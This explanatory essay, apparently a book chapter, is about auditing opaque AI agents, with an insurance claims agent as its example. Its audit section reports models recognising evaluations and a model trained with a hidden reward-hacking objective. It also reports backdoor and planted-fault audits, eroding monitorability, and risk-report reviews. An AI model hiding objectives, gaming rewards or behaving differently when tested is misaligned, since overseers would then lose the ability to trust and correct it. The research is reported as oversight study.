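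This result does not show that language models generally fail to detect corrupted data. The study tested three old models and only one size of error, and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected it. An explainer that detected the error 5 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of missing it 30 times in a row. The prompt printed in the study's appendix was for one concise sentence on why the agent chose its action, and did not include a question about whether the reading looked wrong.

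In another test, the explainers justified plainly wrong actions 80 to 95 per cent of the time, with 20 trials for each model. The study acknowledges that its prompt encouraged them to agree with the agent. It lists possible remedies but tests none. One worth trying for the crash agent is to have the explainer look up the driver's policies itself before it explains the refusal, because the agent's log has no record of the April policy.

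## What can a scientific audit establish about an opaque agent?

An insurer can replay a failed claim because it owns the log and the policy database. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a court-appointed expert, usually has less information and must answer the broader question of whether the agent is safe to rely on for next year's claims, even though nobody can write down the rule it follows.

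### Algorithm, code and run

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns an input into an output, and functional opacity is the lack of this knowledge. Structural transparency means understanding how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion when the system ran, including the data and hardware involved.

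Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew which calculation two standard software packages were meant to perform, but nobody noticed some coding errors until Dark Energy Survey scientists compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of balloon-borne telescopes, so a run can go wrong even when the algorithm and the code are right. Likewise, an auditor could know everything about the crash agent's model and still need the log to learn that the agent's search had returned a lapsed policy.

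Developers write the algorithm that trains a neural network, and training produces weights that carry out a second, learned algorithm that nobody wrote. Anyone with the weights and the input can trace each neuron's response through the layers and calculate the output, but Creel points out that this does not reveal how the learned algorithm arrives at its result, or how much each neuron contributed. Open weights therefore provide no knowledge of the learned algorithm, and only partial knowledge of the code by Creel's standard, which requires understanding how the code produces the result, not just being able to read it.

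An auditor can still find particular faults in an opaque agent. Creel describes how Google researchers generated pictures that an image network would classify as dumbbells. Many of the pictures included an arm holding the weight, which suggested that the training data included few or no pictures of a dumbbell by itself. The researchers could find and correct this gap without knowing the general rule the network used to recognise dumbbells.

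### Instruments that nobody fully understands

Philosophers of science discussed a similar problem before language models existed. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. He was writing about computer simulations, which involve far too many calculations for any human to examine and justify.

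In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that it is unclear which elements are relevant. An adjuster can know all six steps in the crash agent's log, so if those are the relevant elements, the agent is not opaque. If they are the billions of multiplications inside the network, it is doubtful that each one matters to anybody. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is more useful for an audit, which can reduce that difficulty without removing it.

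Other philosophers, whom Beisbart cites, argue that opaque simulations can still produce knowledge. Scientists also rely on instruments whose workings they know little about. A nurse does not need to know how a digital thermometer converts a voltage into a temperature if somebody has checked its readings against known temperatures. On this view, an auditor could validate the crash agent the same way, by checking its decisions in cases where the right answer is known.

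The comparison is fair, but a language model is harder to validate than a thermometer or a simulation. A thermometer that is accurate at 36 and 38 degrees will almost certainly be accurate at 37. Language models are less regular. Siegel and colleagues could reverse a confident answer by adding one adjective, so correct decisions on two similar claims are weaker evidence about a third. A simulation's output is also supposed to satisfy known equations, while the standard for a liability decision is the judgment of adjusters, who sometimes disagree.

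A commenter on Schliesser (2026), *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, pointed out that people also rely on human experts without seeing inside their heads. Another commenter replied that people have much more background familiarity with humans, and that many users expect language models to need no training period and nothing like peer review. The second commenter's objection is an argument for testing an agent at least as thoroughly as a new employee. An insurer, for example, would not normally let a new adjuster settle claims alone in the first week.

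### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose an auditor picks 300 past claims at random, runs the agent on each of them, and finds no serious mistakes. If the agent's true rate of serious mistakes is $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

An agent that gets 1 per cent of claims badly wrong would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.049. Solving $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$ for the failure rate $p$ gives 0.99 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. When a test finds no failures, three divided by the number of trials approximates this limit. If the insurer handles 10,000 such claims a year, the clean result is compatible with up to about 99 serious mistakes a year.

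The limit depends heavily on what the auditor tested:

| Test | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 300 different claims, no failures | 0.99% |
| 300 different claims, one failure | 1.6% |
| 3,000 different claims, no failures | 0.10% |
| 30 claims run ten times each, no failures | Up to 9.5% |
| Only the 15 motorcycle claims among the 300, no failures | 18% |

Running 30 claims ten times each also gives 300 trials, but they are not independent. If the agent always treats a given claim the same way, the repeats add nothing, and the auditor has tested only 30 cases. An insurer could truthfully report an overall failure rate below 1 per cent while knowing very little about a type of claim, such as motorcycle claims, that makes up a twentieth of the total.

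These limits also assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the adjusters who check the decisions notice only 80 per cent of serious mistakes, the limit for 300 clean tests rises from 0.99 to about 1.2 per cent.

The result applies only to claims like those in the sample. If the insurer starts covering delivery riders, or connects the agent to a new policy database, the 300 tests are weak evidence of how well the agent will do. They also cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the 300 files. And because the auditor tested only the agent's decisions, the audit does not show whether the agent had good reasons for the correct ones.

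The same limits apply to claims about a model's internals. A proposed mechanism may fit the inputs used to find it but fail on others, as some of Drori's pronoun circuits did. An auditor who says that a mechanism explains the agent's decisions should also report which inputs they tested it on.

### When the model suspects a test

A random sample of real files represents an agent's ordinary work only if the agent behaves the same way in a test. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

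A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, but this is hard to check when nearly every test case arouses suspicion, because an auditor has few others for comparison. If 96 per cent of 300 test claims aroused suspicion, only 12 would not, and finding no failures in those 12 could not rule out a failure rate of 22 per cent. An ordinary claims file may well give a model less reason for suspicion than a scenario written to tempt it into misbehaving, so the 96 per cent figure may not apply to an insurer's audit. Reviewing a random sample of the agent's live decisions would also help, because those decisions are not tests.

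AISI had warned of such problems in general terms in May, in *Loss of Oversight*. For that report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups. They examined five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training that aims to make it honest. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties that will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them.

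AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, is less pessimistic about the present, saying that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. It also identifies more than twenty ways they could stop working, and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the properties involved. The experts disagreed about several of these, including whether models will stop reasoning in text, and about how much can be learned from honeypots, which are controlled scenarios designed to bring out a model's bad behaviour.

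Interviews can show what informed people expect, but not how quickly it will happen. The December work is stronger evidence because it comes from tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Auditors may therefore need to recheck a method that worked on last year's model before trusting it on this year's.

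### What each level of access adds

Much of what an auditor can establish depends on what the provider lets them see.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the agent fails on sampled cases, and whether changing a fact changes its answer | How a fact affected the answer |
| Activations | Whether the model represents something, such as a driver's nationality | Whether the model uses it, unless the auditor can also change the activations |
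| Weights | Whether a proposed mechanism survives edits to the network, on a copy that stays the same | The general rule the model follows |
| Training data | Which examples and past decisions the model learned from | What it learned from them |

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor who only wants to know whether swapping a driver's nationality changes the liability figure can find out by comparing outputs, and having the weights would not make the answer more certain. Access matters more when the auditor wants to know the cause of a difference or does not know what to look for.

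Researchers can test an audit by planting a fault in a model and asking people who do not know what the fault is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models, the networks that score responses during training. Of the four teams that then investigated the model, the three with access to its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not. Four teams is a very small sample, and because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which was more important.

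Outputs can be enough to detect other kinds of fault. An automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues found 34 of 40 planted biases from decisions alone. Those biases affected ordinary hiring and loan decisions, so a large enough sample could reveal them. Tools that read activations or compare weights have also found planted traits, but in different models, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

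It is tempting to read a success rate like 34 out of 40 as 85 per cent confidence that a model with no findings is clean. That confuses two quantities. Suppose an auditor thinks beforehand that there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault, and uses a method that finds 85 per cent of faults and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that a fault remains is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.15}{0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8} \approx 3.6\%$$

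If real faults are harder to find than planted ones, and the method finds only half of them, the chance is about 11 per cent. Nobody knows what share of real faults the method finds, because researchers can count only the faults they planted or eventually found. People searching for a planted fault also usually know that it exists, which may make them more persistent than an auditor on a routine inspection.

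### When another AI does the auditing

Large models have too many parts for people to examine by hand, so researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it circuits that earlier researchers had located in language models and asked it what each part did. One of these circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

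For each part of a circuit, the agent looked at initial results, proposed three to five hypotheses, and ran experiments to test them. It could see which words a part attended to, apply the logit lens, or patch in activations from another sentence. It repeated this process until it was satisfied, which took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's descriptions matched those that human experts had published for the same circuits.

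On six circuits, the agent's answers often, but not consistently, matched the experts' published answers. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass, did about as well. This suggests that choosing its own experiments helped the agent little, or that the comparison with published answers could not detect the benefit.

Haklay and colleagues found reasons to doubt the comparison between the agent's answers and the experts' published findings. The experts had described one part of a small model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published description would have lost marks for what may have been a better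 answer. Claude also appeared to have memorised the published findings for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues, so a correct answer did not prove that it had learned anything from its experiments.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two parts of a network do the same job, swapping them should not change the result much. The test checks whether the descriptions group the right parts together, but they call it only an initial step that does not solve all the problems they found. Planted faults also avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know the right answer and can leave it unpublished.

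An insurer that hires an AI auditor should therefore ask for its experiments as well as its conclusions. If the auditor reports that the crash agent treats apologies as admissions of fault, a person can remove the apologies from a new set of claims and check whether the liability figures fall. The conclusion then rests on that test, whether a person or an AI proposed it.

### Reviewing a developer's own case

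The best-documented outside reviews of leading models concern much larger risks than a wrong liability figure, but the same questions about evidence and access apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

One of the report's main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment. Anthropic says each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together make a strong one only if they could not all fail for the same reason.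 One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also won't hold for long, since the next model will probably be more capable.

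METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR checked the report's argument without testing the models. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

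METR had more access for two assessments that it published in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it received a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

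More access thus made METR's judgment better informed but harder for outsiders to check. Readers can compare most of the October review's reasoning with the public report, but they have to rely more on METR's competence and independence when reading the November assessment. A claims regulator would face the same choice if a provider offered to show it a model's training data on condition that the details stayed secret. It could reasonably accept, as long as it stated which of its published findings depended on evidence that outsiders couldn't see.

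### Repeating an audit after the model changes

Scientists normally check a finding by repeating the work, which becomes difficult when a company owns the instrument and can change it at any time. University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on 'black-box' tools they cannot control or fully understand* describes this problem in ecology, where researchers use language models, satellite products and animal trackers whose processing they cannot inspect. The study recommends recording versions and settings, comparing several methods, and testing proprietary tools on open datasets.

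The result of a claims audit applies to a particular model, set of instructions and harness. If any of these changes, the 300 clean tests do not necessarily apply to the new version. Checking whether an update has made the agent worse can take far more tests than the original audit. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor would need to test each version on about 2,300 claims.

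Finding out whether the agent has changed takes less work. The auditor can run a fixed set of claims several times on the old version, store the answers, and compare them with the new version's. The repeated runs are necessary because even an unchanged agent's answers vary. Suppose two runs of the old version usually disagree on 10 of 300 liability figures, and the new version disagrees with the old one on 60. The update has clearly changed the agent's behaviour, but the auditor still has to check the 60 claims to see whether the new figures are better or worse.

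Schliesser worries that opacity also makes it harder to learn from failures. Investigators of a plane crash can consult the flight recorder and reassemble the wreckage, and he says language models have nothing equivalent. This is too strong for an agent with a good audit trail, but such a trail does not usually include the model's activations, which investigators can recompute only if they have the weights. Schliesser also quotes a principle from aviation that would suit claims handling: if investigators cannot rule out that a factor caused a crash, that can be reason enough to guard against it.

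An auditor can keep a copy of an open model and test it years later. If a provider withdraws a closed model, people outside the company can still check its stored answers, but they cannot run new tests on it. For example, a driver might appeal an agent's decision on her claim a year later, arguing that her nationality counted against her. The simplest test would be to change her nationality in the file and run the claim again, but the model may no longer be available.

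## When is transparency worth its cost?

An audit can measure an agent's overall failure rate, but an insurance adjuster has to decide whether to accept or overrule the agent on each claim. The agent's explanations are supposed to help her decide. Experiments testing whether such explanations help people have had mixed results, and some of the best-known ones found that transparency made mistakes harder to catch.

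### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment, while others did not.

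People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people did, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The formula priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. More worryingly, people who could see that number stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not.

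The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. In another experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. An insurer could copy both changes cheaply by flagging unusual claims and asking the adjuster for her own liability figure first. However, the participants were members of the public using a short formula, and experts reading text may behave differently.

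### When the explanation comes with a wrong answer

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 prescribing questions each, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.

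The average effect was still positive, at 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would help overall whenever the advice was right more than about 44 per cent of the time, or 52 per cent with the other version's figures. But the harm was uneven. Students who knew the subject well and were suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong, and an insurer would most want people like them as reviewers.

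Citing sources does not reliably keep people from relying on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sources can also mislead. In that study, 46 doctors answered skin-disease questions, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

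In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in 8 of 23. These groups are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, so harder questions might explain some of the difference. But a cited passage can be about the right disease without proving the diagnosis, just as a cited policy document can be real without being the policy that applies.

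*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable medical result. The researchers randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

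The researchers say that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plainer output. The step-by-step version was also right more often than the plainer one, in 80 per cent of cases against 75. On cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. Listing five possible diagnoses was clearly harmful, because radiologists then followed 80 per cent of the wrong answers that came with wrong explanations.

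### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit on logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People scored 48.5 per cent when they saw only the AI's answer, and 72.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation written by a language model, which was better than the AI's own 60 per cent. People who saw the explanation corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who didn't. Each group had only 20 people.

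On visual puzzles, the same researchers found almost the opposite. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy further (48.8 per cent) but made people more confident.

One possible reason is the effort of checking an explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research suggesting that explanations fail when checking them takes as much work as doing the task. A reader can check a verbal argument line by line, but checking a description of a visual pattern means solving much of the puzzle again. If this is right, an adjuster would benefit more from "the policy lapsed on 31 March", which she can look up in a minute, than from a paragraph on why 80 per cent is fair.

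People can still rely on an AI when it leaves out the explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

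### Lawyers and claims staff

There is less evidence about other professions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that no body of evidence yet supports the duties it analyses for lawyers who use AI, because the few studies each test particular tools on particular tasks. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) summarises one of the experiments with law students as showing that AI helps most with well-defined tasks where lawyers can assess its output themselves.

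Kenny and Shah's test with eight adjusters was too small to settle the question for claims staff. Screening written proposals is similar work in some ways. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals with no AI, with unexplained recommendations, or with explained ones. They warn that narrative explanations may make evaluators more likely to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. An insurer should want to know whether a fluent reason for refusal also makes staff more likely to reject unusual but valid claims.

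Explanations don't always change how much people trust an AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people checking factual claims in an experiment rated explanations as helpful, but it found no effect on their confidence or trust. A high satisfaction score from adjusters would therefore be weak evidence that they catch more mistakes.

### Accuracy or reasons in medicine

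In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting accuracy ahead of explanation. Medicine, he argued, has long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still can't fully explain how lithium stabilises mood. Theories about how the body works are often incomplete or wrong, so a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation. On this view, more patients could die if requiring an explanation means using a less accurate system.

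The history of medicine supports him. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors reasonably gave patients drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats. A large trial in the late 1980s found that some of these drugs increased the death rate.

The strongest argument for transparency is that a model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular patient. Someone whose notes wrongly record an allergy can object only if they learn that the allergy affected the decision. Explanations can also expose errors that an accuracy test misses because the test data has the same flaws as the training data. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe an interpretable model that learned from pneumonia data that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma had done better in the hospitals that supplied the data because doctors treated them more intensively. A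 model that sent asthma patients home would score well on test cases from the same hospitals but could kill people in practice.

A prospective trial, which London would want, might catch the asthma fault, but only after exposing patients to it. His argument is also weaker where no such trial exists. Providers can update a model every few months, so trial results may not apply to the current version as they would to a drug, which stays the same. And nobody can run a clean trial of "fair share of liability", because experienced adjusters disagree about the right answer. The case for putting accuracy first is therefore stronger in diagnosis than in claims handling.

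Members of the public seem to make a similar distinction. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two five-day citizens' juries in the UK, with 18 people in each. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in the two healthcare scenarios. Outside healthcare, they valued explanation at least as much, partly because it lets people learn how to do better next time.

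*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Participants rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, high stakes also made them more likely to choose accuracy. The systems were hypothetical, and people affected by a real decision, such as a driver who has just lost an appeal, might answer differently.

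*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that limited transparency made physicians trust AI diagnosis less, even though the AI sometimes gave them useful ideas. An accurate tool might therefore go unused, but the experiments above are a reason not to add explanations only to raise trust.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. It lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but does not name motor claims. Article 13, which Khanna and colleagues quote, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* quotes the requirement that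 these explanations be "clear and meaningful".

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Organisations that depend on the start date can confirm it in the Act's current text.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may matter more for the crash agent, because it covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect people in any sector. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted it in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling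 her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. Any details claimed as trade secrets had to go to the authority or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the interest in secrecy.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under its implementing regulation, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

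None of these rules clearly requires a model that is interpretable by design. The table gives a reading of what would probably satisfy each one:

| Rule | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions covering accuracy, known limits and how to interpret the output | A chain of thought with no account of when the system fails |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A short account of what the AI did, what the staff did and which facts decided the case | The model's weights, or a general description of the software |
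| Data protection, after Dun & Bradstreet | Which data counted, and a tested example of what would have changed the result | A formula, an attribution graph or a list of word scores |
| US credit law | The main factors, from a method shown to be faithful | "Low score", or reasons the model invents afterwards |

A lender that tried to satisfy the last row by simply asking its model for reasons could easily send applicants the wrong ones, since the models' answers often disagreed with the SHAP scores in AlMarri and colleagues' tests. A readable model has a legal advantage because its factors are visible, though a lender could also find an opaque model's factors by testing it carefully.

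### Classifying medical devices

Regulators have their own decisions to automate. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, compared models that read descriptions of medical devices and assign each device to one of China's three risk classes. The trained models used 42,000 descriptions. The researchers also rated each model from one to five for interpretability. The table shows some of the results:

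| Model | Accuracy | Reported running time | Interpretability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 88.3% | 0.003 seconds | 3 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 86% | 0.05 seconds | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 0.02 seconds | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion weights | 45.9% | 4 seconds | 5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 45.5% | 0.5 seconds | 5 |

The table's comparison, in which the most interpretable models seem to do worst, is unfair because the language models were small and got no examples or training for the task, while the others learned from thousands of labelled devices. The paper also gives the language models' sample as 1,000 devices in one place and 10 in another, and 45.9 per cent cannot be a score on 10 devices.

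The ratings are a bigger problem. The language models got five out of five because they can explain themselves in plain language, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Han and colleagues show one of them putting a high-risk device in the medium-risk class and giving a sensible-sounding explanation. Logistic regression is normally easy to interpret, but here its inputs were 768 unnamed numbers from BERT, so its accuracy doesn't show what a model based on readable words would achieve. The researchers checked their conclusions with a panel of eight experts simulated by GPT-4.

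In the study, the neural network made about a third fewer mistakes than logistic regression and also ran faster. It was also much better at recognising the lowest-risk devices, scoring 0.50 against 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy doesn't show such differences, and a regulator would care more about a dangerous device classed as low-risk than a harmless one classed as high-risk.

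### A worked choice for the crash agent

Suppose the insurer can use either an opaque or a readable model to decide 10,000 claims a year, with an adjuster reviewing every decision. All the numbers are invented. The opaque model gets 8 per cent of claims wrong and the readable one gets 10 per cent wrong. Adjusters catch 30 per cent of the opaque model's mistakes and 50 per cent of the readable model's, because they can see which step failed in the readable model. Reviewing a claim costs £5 with the opaque model and £8 with the readable one, because there is more to read. Correcting a mistake costs £50, and missing one costs £1,000 in appeals and repayments.

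The yearly cost is

$$N\,\bigl[\,r + e\,\bigl(c f + (1-c) L\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the number of claims, $r$ the cost of reviewing one, $e$ the model's error rate, $c$ the share of mistakes that adjusters catch, $f$ the cost of correcting a mistake and $L$ the cost of missing one.

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes made | 800 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes caught | 240 | 500 |
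| Mistakes missed | 560 | 500 |
| Cost of review | £50,000 | £80,000 |
| Cost of corrections | £12,000 | £25,000 |
| Cost of missed mistakes | £560,000 | £500,000 |
| Total | £622,000 | £605,000 |

The readable model makes more mistakes but is slightly cheaper, because fewer of them reach drivers. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse this:

| Change | Opaque total | Readable total |
|---|---|---|
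| A missed mistake costs £500 | £342,000 | £355,000 |
| Adjusters catch only 40% of the readable model's mistakes | £622,000 | £700,000 |
| Nobody reviews the decisions | £800,000 | £1,000,000 |
| The opaque model's error rate falls to 4% | £336,000 | £605,000 |
| The readable model's error rate also falls to 8% | £622,000 | £500,000 |

With the original figures, the preferred model changes when a missed mistake costs about £717, or when adjusters catch about 48 per cent of the readable model's mistakes. The formula leaves out correct decisions that reviewers overturn. If the readable model's explanations led reviewers to do this in 1 per cent more cases, that would add 90 mistakes and more than cancel the model's advantage of 60.

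The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to guess. An increase from 30 to 50 per cent is about what Cohen and colleagues found on the logic questions, but the apartment experiments showed that transparency can lower the rate. The insurer could measure the catch rate by putting claims with known mistakes among the adjusters' ordinary files, with some adjusters using each model.

A missed mistake can cost the person it affects more than it costs the company using the model. A wrongly refused driver might lose £3,000, but if few drivers appeal, the average cost to the insurer might be only £300. The insurer would then choose the opaque model, while a regulator who also counted the driver's loss would choose the readable one. A duty to give reasons would bring the two choices closer together, because more drivers would learn that they had grounds to appeal.
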